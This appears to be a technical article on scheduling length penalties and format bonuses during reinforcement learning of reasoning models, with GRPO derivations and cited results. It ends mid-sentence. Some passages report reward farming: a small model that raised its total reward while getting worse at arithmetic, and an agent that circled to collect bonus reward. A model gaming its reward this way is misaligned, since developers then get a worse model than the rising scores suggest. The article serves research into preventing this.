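# Scheduling auxiliary reward weights during reasoning reinforcement learning

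## What is scheduled in reasoning reinforcement learning, and why

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer, often using thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and each update makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The main score is the correctness reward, which a response earns by reaching a verified right answer. Many training recipes add auxiliary rewards for other things, such as a short response or an answer in the expected format. They also set a response cap, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can generate in a response.

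A schedule is a rule that changes the weights of auxiliary rewards during training. A developer might leave a length penalty off for the first hundred updates, or reduce a format bonus to zero once the model has learned the format. Developers hope to get the benefit of an auxiliary reward without the harm it can do to accuracy when applied at the wrong time. It is still unclear whether scheduling prevents that harm or only delays it.

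### The training loop

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts, each with a known answer or a set of tests. The model samples several responses, called rollouts, to each prompt, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a recipe for shortening the output of reasoning models, sampled 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 per batch. A verifier then compares each rollout's final answer with the reference, or runs its code against the tests, and returns a correctness reward, typically 1 or 0. The standard name for this setting, used in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which distinguishes it from training on human preferences.

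The next quantity is the advantage, which determines how strongly the update changes a rollout's probability. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. The updated model then samples the next batch.

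Timing could matter because the model generates its own training data. A penalty that discourages long responses at step 50 changes which responses are available for training at step 60.

### The reward and its additions

With auxiliary terms included, the total reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ at training step $t$ is

$$R_t(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_k w_k(t)\, a_k(x,y),$$

where $r$ is the correctness reward, each $a_k$ is an auxiliary term and $w_k(t)$ is its weight at that step. If every $w_k$ is constant, and nothing inside the terms changes either, there is no schedule. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the general case in much the same way, as a task reward plus an added term that the trainer revises during learning. In that framework the learner trains on the sum, but the task reward alone remains the measure of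 success. For a reasoning model this means judging a schedule by accuracy and ignoring how high the total reward climbs.

A length penalty lowers the reward as the response grows. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, then criticises, the simplest version. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 minus a small factor times its length, and a wrong answer receives 0, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being short. Other versions penalise every response for its length, including wrong ones.

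A format bonus rewards the model for putting its answer where the verifier can find it. *General-Reasoner* (2025) used a penalty instead, giving a reward of −0.5 whenever its program could not extract an answer. Once every rollout earns the same format reward, that reward is saturated, and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that it then drops out of the GRPO advantage.

Partial-credit rewards give the model credit for incomplete solutions, for instance based on the share of tests a program passes. They help the model learn when full solutions are rare, but also let it earn reward without ever fully solving a problem.

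The response cap limits compute, but it often acts as a length penalty too. Suppose the cap is 4,000 tokens and cut-off answers score zero. A rollout that would have reached the right answer at token 5,000 scores the same as a wrong one, while a correct rollout of 3,900 tokens keeps its full reward, so the update favours the shorter response. Liu and colleagues call this truncation the simplest length penalty. At the start of their training, all 16 rollouts scored zero on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because every one of them overran the limit. If the trainer dropped cut-off rollouts from the update instead, the cap would save compute without itself penalising any response. Some recipes introduce the penalty gradually. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), it rises linearly across a buffer zone before the maximum length, so with a 16,000-token maximum and a 4,000-token buffer, a response of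 14,000 tokens would receive half the penalty. A rollout that reaches the maximum unfinished always receives the full penalty.

Small-looking weights on these terms can do a lot of harm. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with GRPO and a constant penalty of 0.005 per token on every response. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the mean response shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 by step 50, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Putting those figures into the reward formula shows what happened:

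| | Accuracy | Mean length | Length charge | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.392 | 0.147 |
| Step 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.241 | 0.175 |
| Step 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.147 | 0.209 |

The total reward rose throughout while the model got worse at arithmetic. This is reward farming, which means raising total reward through an auxiliary term without solving the task better. The rapid fall in length and accuracy together is called a length collapse. Similar failures occurred long before language models. Bahrpeyma cites an agent from 1998 that earned extra reward for making progress on a bicycle and learned to ride in circles to collect it. The Llama run does not show that a delay would have helped, though, because a weight that deducts 0.39 out of a possible 1 from a typical answer might do the same damage whenever it is introduced.

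### The shapes a schedule can take

The simplest schedule is a step switch. The weight might be 0 up to step 100 and 0.2 from step 101. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) introduced its length penalty in roughly this way. A ramp raises the weight gradually, for example linearly from 0 at step 100 to 0.2 at step 200. Both schedules give the auxiliary reward a warmup, a period in which it is off or weak.

Decay lowers a weight during training, which suits terms meant to disappear. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) compares three forms of decay on a term that makes the model imitate a teacher, and the same formulas can be applied unchanged to a reward weight. With a horizon of $N$ updates, linear decay sets the weight at update $t$ to $\max(1 - t/N,\ 0)$, and cosine decay sets it to $\tfrac{1}{2}[1+\cos(\pi t/N)]$ until it reaches 0 at update $N$. The third form holds the weight at 1 through update $N$ and then drops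 it to 0. For $N = 80$, linear and cosine decay both give 0.5 at update 40, but at update 20 the linear weight is 0.75 and the cosine weight is 0.85.

A schedule can also change the shape of a reward term without changing its weight. *DocPO* (2026) raises a score between 0 and 1 to a power that grows during training. A score of 0.8 earns 0.8 when the exponent is 1, 0.64 when it is 2 and 0.41 when it is 4, so partial credit shrinks while a perfect score still earns 1.

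A staged schedule changes a value in a few large jumps, with a long stretch of training between them. For example, a token budget (a target length that a reward encourages) might be 8,000 tokens for 200 steps, 6,000 for the next 200, and then 4,000. This gives the model time to adapt to each target before the next change.

All of these can change at preset training steps, but a measured trigger ties the change to the model's progress. In *Not All Tokens Matter*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) use the slope of a straight line fitted to recent batch accuracy. Their method, BINGO, rewards longer reasoning in wrong answers while accuracy is climbing. Once the slope drops below a threshold, a penalty replaces this reward and grows linearly. With a threshold of 0.5 percentage points per step, batch accuracies of 50%, 52% and 54% would keep the penalty off, while 60%, 61% and 60%, whose fitted slope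 is zero, would start it. *AALC* (2025) instead uses a target accuracy as the trigger and moves the target as validation accuracy improves. Other rules have no single switching point. For example, the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that continually resets the penalty coefficient from the current accuracy rate.

### Two hypotheses about timing

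The case for scheduling rests on what may be called the exploration hypothesis, that a length penalty applied early in training discourages long attempts at hard problems before the model has learned from them. The model rarely solves such problems at that stage, and its solutions tend to be long. Later updates can't reinforce a kind of response the model no longer samples, so removing the penalty does not bring those attempts back. If this is right, the timing of the penalty affects the final model. BINGO (Liu et al.) states explicitly that a static penalty compresses the reasoning before accuracy has converged.

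The rival view, the final-weight hypothesis, is that a model drifts towards whatever length and accuracy its current reward favours. If so, a late penalty would produce the same losses as an early one, only later.

Oddly, the derivation that BINGO's designers offer for their schedule fits the final-weight hypothesis better. They treat accuracy as a function $\mathrm{Acc}(L)$ of response length, which rises and then flattens, and subtract a penalty $\lambda L$. The model comes to rest where one more token adds exactly as much accuracy as it costs:

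$$\frac{d}{dL}\mathrm{Acc}(L) = \lambda.$$

For the invented curve $\mathrm{Acc}(L) = 0.8\,(1 - e^{-L/1000})$, a weight of 0.0001 per token gives a resting length of about 2,080 tokens and an accuracy of 70%. Doubling the weight gives about 1,390 tokens and 60%. These results don't depend on when the weight was introduced. The derivation includes an inequality that favours the schedule, but both resting lengths in it are scored at the schedule's final weight, so the difference is zero if the static run uses the same weight. For a schedule to win at equal final weight, the curve must depend on the training history, so that a model trained without the length penalty at first gets more accuracy out of 2,080 tokens than one penalized from the start. The two hypotheses differ mainly on whether this happens, and settling it takes an experiment.

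General theory does not settle the question either. The classical safety result for added rewards covers potential-based shaping, in which each move earns the discounted value of the new state minus the value of the old one. Over a whole episode these amounts add up to the same constant for every policy, which guarantees that the best policy stays the best. A length penalty cannot have this form, because it must give two correct answers of different lengths different scores. Even for terms that do have this form, Bahrpeyma notes, multiplying the term by a changing weight loses the guarantee unless the weight goes inside the potential. The guarantee also concerns only which policies are optimal, whereas the exploration hypothesis is entirely about the path a learner takes in finite time.

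The limited evidence points both ways. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) varied the strength of a penalty with everything else fixed. At a strength of 1.0, responses became much shorter and performance gains were limited. Lower strengths let performance improve and then level off, and the final recipe used 0.33. The weight clearly matters a great deal, but the sweep did not vary its timing. A result from *DLER* counts against the strict final-weight view. Liu and colleagues found that response length in a run with a 4,000-token limit stalled at about 2,000 tokens. When they discarded prompts whose rollouts all scored zero or all scored one, length fell at first and then climbed back towards the limit. Both runs used the same reward rule but ended with different results, so models can get stuck in the way the exploration hypothesis requires. However, Liu and colleagues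 fixed the problem by changing which prompts they used, without a schedule.

Direct comparisons of schedules tend not to separate the two explanations. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025), which trains models to reason over retrieved documents, tested several ways of decaying its auxiliary weights. Linear decay did worst, with an average drop of 2.35 points in exact-match accuracy, and it also did worse than fixed weights. The proposed explanation is that the auxiliary signal faded too early. That may be right, but decaying and fixed weights end at different values, so the final-weight hypothesis can also explain the result.

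### The comparisons that can tell them apart

Separating the hypotheses takes four training runs, or arms, with the same model, data and optimiser. Suppose the schedule under test is a ramp that starts at step 100 and reaches its final weight of 0.2 at step 200:

| Arm | Weight at step 50 | Step 150 | Step 300 | What comparison with the ramp tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary term | 0 | 0 | 0 | What the term costs or adds overall |
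| Constant from the first step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Whether early pressure does lasting harm |
| Late constant | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Whether a gradual arrival beats a sudden one |
| Schedule (ramp) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | |

Published work often compares a scheduled auxiliary reward only with training that has no auxiliary reward, which cannot isolate the effect of timing. In BINGO's ablation, for example, the dynamic length reward on its own scored 79.0% on the MATH500 benchmark with 2,204 tokens, against 81.4% with 2,771 tokens for ordinary training. This comparison doesn't show whether a constant length reward would have reduced accuracy more. If a measurement triggers the change in weight, the experiment also needs a control whose schedule is fixed in advance and changes at about the same time, because the benefit may come from the timing alone. *Guide, Then Let Go* includes something close to this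 control. Its trigger withdrew the teacher at updates 52, 29 and 29 in three environments, and it also ran linear decays that reached zero at those same updates.

Equal final length matters because accuracy depends on length even under a constant penalty. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained otherwise matched models under constant length penalties of different strengths. In many settings, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% at around 6,600 tokens with a penalty, but only 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens without one. A schedule could therefore appear to gain five points only because it ended at a better length, which a different constant weight would also have reached. For a fair comparison, each arm should be trained at several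 final weights and accuracies compared where the lengths match. Runs at equal final weight are also useful because they show whether timing changed where training settled.

Runs with the same number of training steps can use different amounts of compute. Nohara and colleagues followed the usual practice of giving every run within a task setting the same number of steps. But if the constant arm averages 2,000 tokens per rollout over the first 200 steps and the late arm averages 6,000, the late arm has generated three times as much text by the time its penalty begins. Any advantage it shows may come from training on more text. Counting generated tokens as well as steps reveals this difference.

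The late arm also needs enough steps after its penalty starts. If the penalty starts at step 200 and the run stops at step 220, delaying it may seem to preserve accuracy only because the model has not finished shortening its answers. The comparison has to continue until length and accuracy both stop changing.

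## What a weight does to the update

A schedule sets the weights in the reward, but the update uses only the advantages calculated from that reward. Under GRPO, this calculation can cancel a weight, so in some groups a length penalty with a weight of 0.002 has the same effect as one with a weight of 0.2.

In symbols, for a group with total rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, the GRPO advantage of rollout $i$ is

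$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

To see where the weights go, count the correctness reward as one more term, with weight 1. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of term $k$ within the group, and let $z_{k,i}$ be the number of those standard deviations by which rollout $i$ beats the group's mean on that term. Rearranging the definition then gives

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\, z_{k,i}.$$

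The fraction is the term's effective weight. The developer chooses $w_k$, but $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_R$ depend on what the model samples for that prompt. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn sheet music into programs, similarly warns that a high-variance reward component can dominate the advantage even when the other components have sizeable weights.

### Where the weight cancels

Suppose four rollouts score 1, 1, 0 and 0 for correctness, and all four earn a format bonus of 0.5. The totals are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. They would be the same with no bonus or with a bonus of 5, so annealing the bonus does not change the advantages when every rollout in the group earns it.

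The bonus affects the advantages again as soon as one rollout misses it. If the fourth rollout breaks the format, the advantages become 0.96, 0.96, −0.58 and −1.35. If all four answers are wrong and only the fourth breaks the format, the advantages are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth, whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.005. Only the format term varies in that group, so $\sigma_R$ equals $w_k\sigma_k$ and the effective weight is exactly 1.

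A length term is in this position whenever a group's answers are all right or all wrong. The length reward in *Kimi k1.5* gives the shortest rollout in a group 0.5 and the longest −0.5, with the others on a straight line between them. Right answers receive this score in full, and wrong answers receive it only where it is negative. For four right answers of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, the scores are 0.5, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.5, and their standard deviation is 0.373. A weight $w$ multiplies both the scores and the standard deviation, so it cancels, and GRPO's advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 at any positive weight. If all four answers are wrong, the advantages are 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63, again at any positive weight. (These figures divide by $G$ inside the standard deviation. Dividing by $G-1$, as some calculations do, shrinks them all by the same factor.)

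A slow ramp therefore acts as a switch in these groups. The table shows how the earlier example ramp, from 0 at step 100 to 0.2 at step 200, affects the correct 2,000-token answer. In the mixed group, the 1,000-token and 2,000-token answers are correct and the other two are wrong. All figures are calculated from the published formulas and are not experimental results.

| Step | Weight | GRPO, all four right | GRPO, two of four right | Subtracting the mean only, all four right |
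|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.002 | −1.34 | 1.00 | −0.001 |
| 150 | 0.1 | −1.34 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| 200 | 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.86 | −0.10 |

In practice the switch is slightly gradual, because implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantage in the all-right group would be −1.18 at step 101 and −1.32 by step 110. The ramp still lasts only a few steps instead of the hundred the developer asked for.

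In the four-arm comparison described earlier, the ramp and the late constant are therefore almost the same treatment in uniform groups and differ only in mixed ones. If most groups are uniform, finding no difference between those two arms is weak evidence about whether raising the weight gradually helps.

Uniform groups can be common. If each of 16 rollouts has an independent 90% chance of being right, all 16 will be right in 19% of groups. That share rises to 44% at 95% and 85% at 99%. So if the weight stays constant as the model improves, the update can respond only to length in a growing share of groups. All-wrong groups can also be common early in training, as they were in *DLER*.

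The size of the length differences also cancels, so right answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens get the same four advantages as answers evenly spaced from 500 to 2,000 tokens. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove this for two rollouts, where two wrong answers of different lengths get advantages of size 1 at any penalty weight. They then contradict their own equation by writing that the advantage diverges as the two lengths converge. With the standard deviation calculated as above, no advantage in a group of $G$ can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 3.87 for 16 rollouts.

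Their training runs give some sign that the weight matters less than its size suggests. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, for 1,200 steps with a fixed brevity bonus on right answers and a length term on wrong answers, weighted at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. All three runs ended in length collapse, and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 88.8% before training to between 61.8% and 66.2%. The run with the smallest weight collapsed first. Cancellation would explain why a tenfold difference in weight had so little effect, but the evidence is weak because one of the two runs with no length term on wrong answers also collapsed. The reward formula as printed also gives wrong answers a higher score as they get longer, which is the opposite of the penalty that Lee and colleagues analyse.

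One remedy is to discard the uniform groups, as *DLER* did. This works if the filter uses correctness alone. A filter that uses total reward will keep a group whose answers are all correct, because answers of different lengths have different totals.

Another option is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The update in *Kimi k1.5* only subtracts the group's mean reward. In a group where every answer is correct, its advantages are therefore proportional to the length reward's weight $w$, and a weight of 0.1 produces advantages half as large as a weight of 0.2. Kimi's length reward and warmup would have a different effect in a GRPO run, which divides by the standard deviation.

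Subtracting only the mean has its own drawback. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried it on a model learning to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, standard GRPO produced the required format 76% of the time. Without division by the standard deviation, it never did, although accuracy was nearly the same (29.3%, compared with 30.2% for standard GRPO). Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The change in effective weights may be another explanation, though they did not test it. Without the division, a format difference of 1 is small relative to correctness differences of up to 6, and it is no longer magnified in groups where correctness is tied.

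### Right answers with negative advantages

In mixed groups the weight does have a graded effect, but a strong enough penalty can turn a right answer's advantage negative. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, work through a group of six rollouts. Three are right, at 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and three are wrong. On correctness alone, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −1. A length penalty on the right answers then changes the rewards to 0.73, 0.60, 0.20, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is about 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.30, which gives these advantages:

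| Rollout | Reward | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 0.73 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Right, 2,500 tokens | 0.60 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | 0.20 | 1 | −0.17 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | −1 | −0.85 |

(The last column is calculated from unrounded rewards. The rounded ones give −0.18 for the third answer.) The update now makes a right answer less likely, even though that answer still has a higher reward than any wrong answer.

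It is easy to derive when this happens. Let $p$ be the share of the group that is right, $d_i$ the deduction from right answer $i$, and $\bar d$ the average deduction among the right answers. The group's mean reward is $p(1-\bar d)$, so answer $i$ falls below it when

$$d_i > (1-p) + p\,\bar d.$$

In the example, the threshold is about 0.75 and the long answer loses 0.80. If the penalty can never deduct more than $w$ and wrong answers score zero, no right answer can have a negative advantage until more than $1-w$ of the group is right. With 16 rollouts, that takes at least 13 right answers at a maximum deduction of 0.2, 15 at 0.1, and all 16 at 0.05. Ramping up the weight therefore gradually widens the range of groups in which a right answer can lose probability, as the designer intends. But rising accuracy also makes such groups more common, even if the weight never changes.

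Dividing by the standard deviation does not affect the sign, so skipping that step and subtracting only the mean does not help. Li and colleagues make this point about RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others.

They regard these negative advantages as the root cause of the accuracy lost under length penalties. The harm seems more limited, because a modest penalty flips the sign only on prompts that the model already solves most of the time, where shorter right answers can gain the probability that longer ones lose. On a hard prompt with two right answers in 16, even a deduction of 0.8 leaves a right answer's advantage positive. The danger is probably spillover between prompts. They all share the same network, so discouraging a 4,000-token solution to an easy problem may also discourage the long solution that a hard problem needs.

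DRPO, which Li and colleagues propose, compares right answers only with one another. Each right answer gets a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, where $\ell_i$ is 1 minus its length as a fraction of the maximum, and the weights average 1. For the three right answers above and a maximum of 8,000 tokens, the weights are 1.10, 1.04 and 0.86 at $\lambda = 1$, and 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15 at $\lambda = 0.1$. They are never negative, and they change smoothly with $\lambda$ even when every answer in the group is right, so a gradual schedule for $\lambda$ would change the update gradually.

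With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DRPO shortened answers on GSM8K by 77% and lost 1.1% in performance, while the next-best method shortened them by 68% and lost 4.3%. But DRPO also replaces GRPO's objective, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from avoiding negative advantages.

### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, keeps the division but applies it to each reward on its own. It standardises correctness within the group, standardises length within the group, and only then multiplies by the weights and adds:

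$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, z_{k,i}.$$

A further normalisation across the whole batch keeps the overall scale steady. The effective weight is now $w_k$ instead of the $w_k\sigma_k/\sigma_R$ in the GRPO formula above.

Liu and colleagues designed it to recover distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose there are two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 when one rollout earns both rewards and the other earns neither, and also when one earns a single reward and the other none. GDPO gives ±1.41 in the first case and ±0.71 in the second. (They divide by $G-1$ in the standard deviation. Dividing by $G$ would give 2 and 1.)

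It also makes a ramp take effect gradually again in groups where every answer is right, although this follows from the formula and the GDPO experiments did not test it. For the 2,000-token answer in the table, the advantage before batch normalisation would be −0.003 at step 101, −0.13 at step 150 and −0.27 at step 200. Batch normalisation rescales all the groups together, so the weight still determines how much this group influences the update relative to groups with both right and wrong answers. If every answer in the batch were right, the weight would cancel again.

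Even so, restoring the weight in the formula did not make training respond smoothly to it. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a distilled reasoning model, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and a length reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. They lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME responses over the limit changed by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. Since GDPO was almost as insensitive as GRPO, cancellation cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues argue that the length reward is much easier to earn than the correctness reward, so the model optimizes for it first at most weights.

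Giving the length reward only for correct answers did help. Under GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of responses over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this condition in place, lowering the weight steadily raised that share. The condition removes all length pressure from groups where every answer is wrong, because every rollout in them scores zero on both rewards. It doesn't change groups where every answer is correct.

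GDPO has a weakness where a reward is nearly saturated. If every rollout earns exactly the same format reward, the standardised scores are zero and the term drops out, as it does in GRPO. But if the reward comes from a graded score, small random differences usually remain, and GDPO stretches them to full size. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, which proposes weights that adapt to each reward's spread, describe a group in which leftover noise of ±0.05 becomes ±1.41. The following rewards, invented for illustration, reproduce those standardised values:

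| Rollout | Correctness | Nearly saturated score | Raw total | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.73 − 1.41 = 0.32 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.58 + 1.41 = 0.84 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.58 |

GDPO ranks a wrong answer above the only right one because of a 0.1 difference in a score that is no longer very informative. GRPO, which adds the raw rewards before normalizing, would keep the right answer far ahead. GRPO has trouble only when the noise is as large as the useful signal in absolute terms, which He and colleagues illustrate with a reward that the model is just starting to earn. The misranking gives developers using GDPO a good reason to gradually lower the weight of a reward that has nearly saturated. Under GRPO, the same change may make no difference.

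### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The points above concern single updates. The potential-based shaping result mentioned earlier addresses the separate question of whether an auxiliary reward changes the optimal policy.

In the standard setting a learner moves through states. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each new token leads to the next state. A potential $\Phi(s)$ is any function that gives each state a value, for example an estimate of how close a partial solution is to being finished. Potential-based shaping pays the learner

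$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. Over a response of $T$ tokens, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the ends survive:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that when episodes end, as responses do, the guarantee holds only if the final potential is zero. The shaping rewards then sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt and so cannot change which response is best.

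Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved a partial converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy. As Bahrpeyma stresses, this means that no other form is safe in all environments, though a given term may still be harmless in a particular one.

An ordinary length penalty nearly qualifies, but it fails the boundary condition. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi(s)$ is $-w$ times the number of tokens so far, each new token reduces the reward by $w$, as it would under a per-token penalty. The theorem requires the final potential to be zero, but after 2,000 tokens it is $-2000w$. Setting it to zero would add the whole $2000w$ back on the last token, leaving no length pressure.

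When GRPO scores whole responses, a valid potential-based term adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every rollout in the group, so it cancels from the advantages just as a saturated format bonus does. The term therefore has no effect on the update. It could only help in a method that assigns credit to individual steps or tokens.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that change during learning. The added reward becomes

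$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the learner reached the two states. The intermediate terms still cancel, because the value that the learner receives on reaching a state is the value it gives up on leaving. They tested this in a maze by assigning random potentials between 0 and 50 that never settled down. Over 100 repetitions the learner still found the 41-step optimal route, although it took longer than without the added reward.

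The earlier warning about multiplying a potential-based term by a changing weight applies when the weight changes mid-episode. Suppose the potential is 0.2 at the start, 0.6 in the middle and 0 at the end, with $\gamma = 1$, and the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 after the first move. Multiplying each shaping reward by the current weight gives a total of $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$. A route with a middle potential of 0.3 would get $0.1 - 0.15 = -0.05$, so the term gives the first route a higher total. Multiplying the potential by the weight before taking differences gives −0.2 on both routes. This problem is rare in language-model training because the weight normally changes between updates and stays fixed while a response is written and scored.

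The classical way to handle terms outside the potential-based form is to remove them. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that an earlier method for turning arbitrary advice into a changing potential could alter the optimal policy, despite a published proof that it would not. Their replacement lets the advice bias the learner's choices at first and gradually reduces that bias to zero. In their experiments, the learner still reached the optimal policy when the advice was misleading. This supports annealing a format or partial-credit bonus all the way to zero, but it does not cover a length penalty that is still active at the end of training, even if it was introduced gradually.

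### The optimum and the path

If a penalty stays on, its final weight determines the optimum, the policy that maximises the expected value of $r + w_{\text{final}}\,a$. The constant, ramp and late-constant arms therefore have the same optimum, so the schedule can make a lasting difference only by changing which policy a finite run reaches.

Theory allows for such differences. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several classical algorithms, adding a fixed potential-based reward produces the same updates as starting the learner with different value estimates. The shaping changes where learning starts but not its goal. Devlin and Kudenko likewise conclude that, for a single learner, a changing potential affects exploration only temporarily, but the convergence result behind this claim requires the learner to try every action in every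 state infinitely often. They also tested a two-learner game with several stable outcomes. The pair learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time without shaping, and more often with random shaping rewards. The shaping affected which stable outcome the learners reached without changing the set of stable outcomes.

Training a language model samples only a small fraction of its possible responses. Suppose a model attempts a long method on 1% of its rollouts for a certain kind of problem. In a batch of 512 such prompts with 16 rollouts each, about 76 groups will contain at least one attempt. If an early length penalty lowers the rate to 0.01%, the expected number of such groups falls below one. The long method may still be part of the optimal policy, and its probability is never exactly zero, but each update will contain few or no examples of it to reinforce. This invented example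 illustrates the exploration hypothesis by showing how a temporary penalty could have an effect that outlasts it. It is not evidence that real penalties lower the rate that far.

GRPO divides by $\sigma_R$, so groups with little variation in reward count for more, including groups in which every answer is correct and only length varies. When improving one prompt lowers the reward on another, training therefore need not settle at the maximum of the average reward. Lowering the final weight changes which policy maximizes that average, but it doesn't reduce the length pressure from a solved prompt until the weight is zero. The final-weight hypothesis applies most clearly to updates that subtract only the mean.

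Lee and colleagues did two runs with a brevity bonus on right answers only, using the same reward weights and number of steps but different random seeds. One finished at 84.4% accuracy on MATH500 with an average of 2,255 tokens, while the other collapsed to 59.6% with 591. Leaving the format reward aside, the collapsed run also ended with a lower reward on those problems. The bonus was worth at most 0.3 per right answer, so that run could average no more than $0.596 \times 1.3 = 0.775$, while the other averaged 0.844 from correctness alone.

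In the Llama run from *Selective Latent Thinking*, by contrast, the worse model earned the higher reward, so the penalty needs to be smaller or different. A collapse that lowers total reward is a better candidate for scheduling, because training failed to reach a policy that scores higher on the same reward. However, the better of Lee and colleagues' two runs may only have been collapsing more slowly. Between steps 1,000 and 1,200, its responses shrank from 2,571 to 2,255 tokens and its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 84.4%.

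## Choosing when to switch on a length penalty

The practice of leaving a length penalty off at first goes back to *Kimi k1.5*, the 2025 technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's responses grew much longer during reinforcement learning. The extra length improved performance but made training and use expensive, so the Kimi team added the length reward described earlier. For response $i$, in a group whose shortest and longest responses have $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ tokens, the score is

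$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}.$$

Wrong answers receive $\min(0,\lambda_i)$ instead. If all the responses have the same length, they all receive zero. Wrong answers also help set the scale, because the shortest or longest response may be wrong. Suppose a group has wrong answers of 300 and 2,300 tokens and right answers of 1,500 and 2,000. The right answers receive −0.1 and −0.35, while the 300-token wrong answer receives 0.

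In preliminary experiments, the team found that this penalty could slow early training. They proposed to "gradually warm up" the penalty, but the schedule they describe is a single step, with no length penalty at first and then a constant one for the rest of training. Their description does not include the switching step, the penalty's weight or an ablation against a penalty that is on from the start.

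Slower training is also a milder problem than lasting damage, because a run that learns slowly under a penalty may still reach the same final accuracy. In that case, the warmup saves time without improving the final model. The exploration hypothesis is the stronger claim that some of the damage is permanent. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the team later tried a different schedule called Toggle, which alternates between phases with and without a token budget.

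### How Short-RL restricts the penalty

In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of a delayed penalty. They first applied Kimi's length reward from the start of training on logic puzzles, at several weights. Responses quickly became very short, and accuracy became unstable or fell. They attributed this to the pressure to shorten wrong answers, which discourages exploratory attempts, and to the competition between brevity and learning early in training.

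Their method, Short-RL, adds a length reward with weight 1 to the task reward. When the reward is on, it has the form

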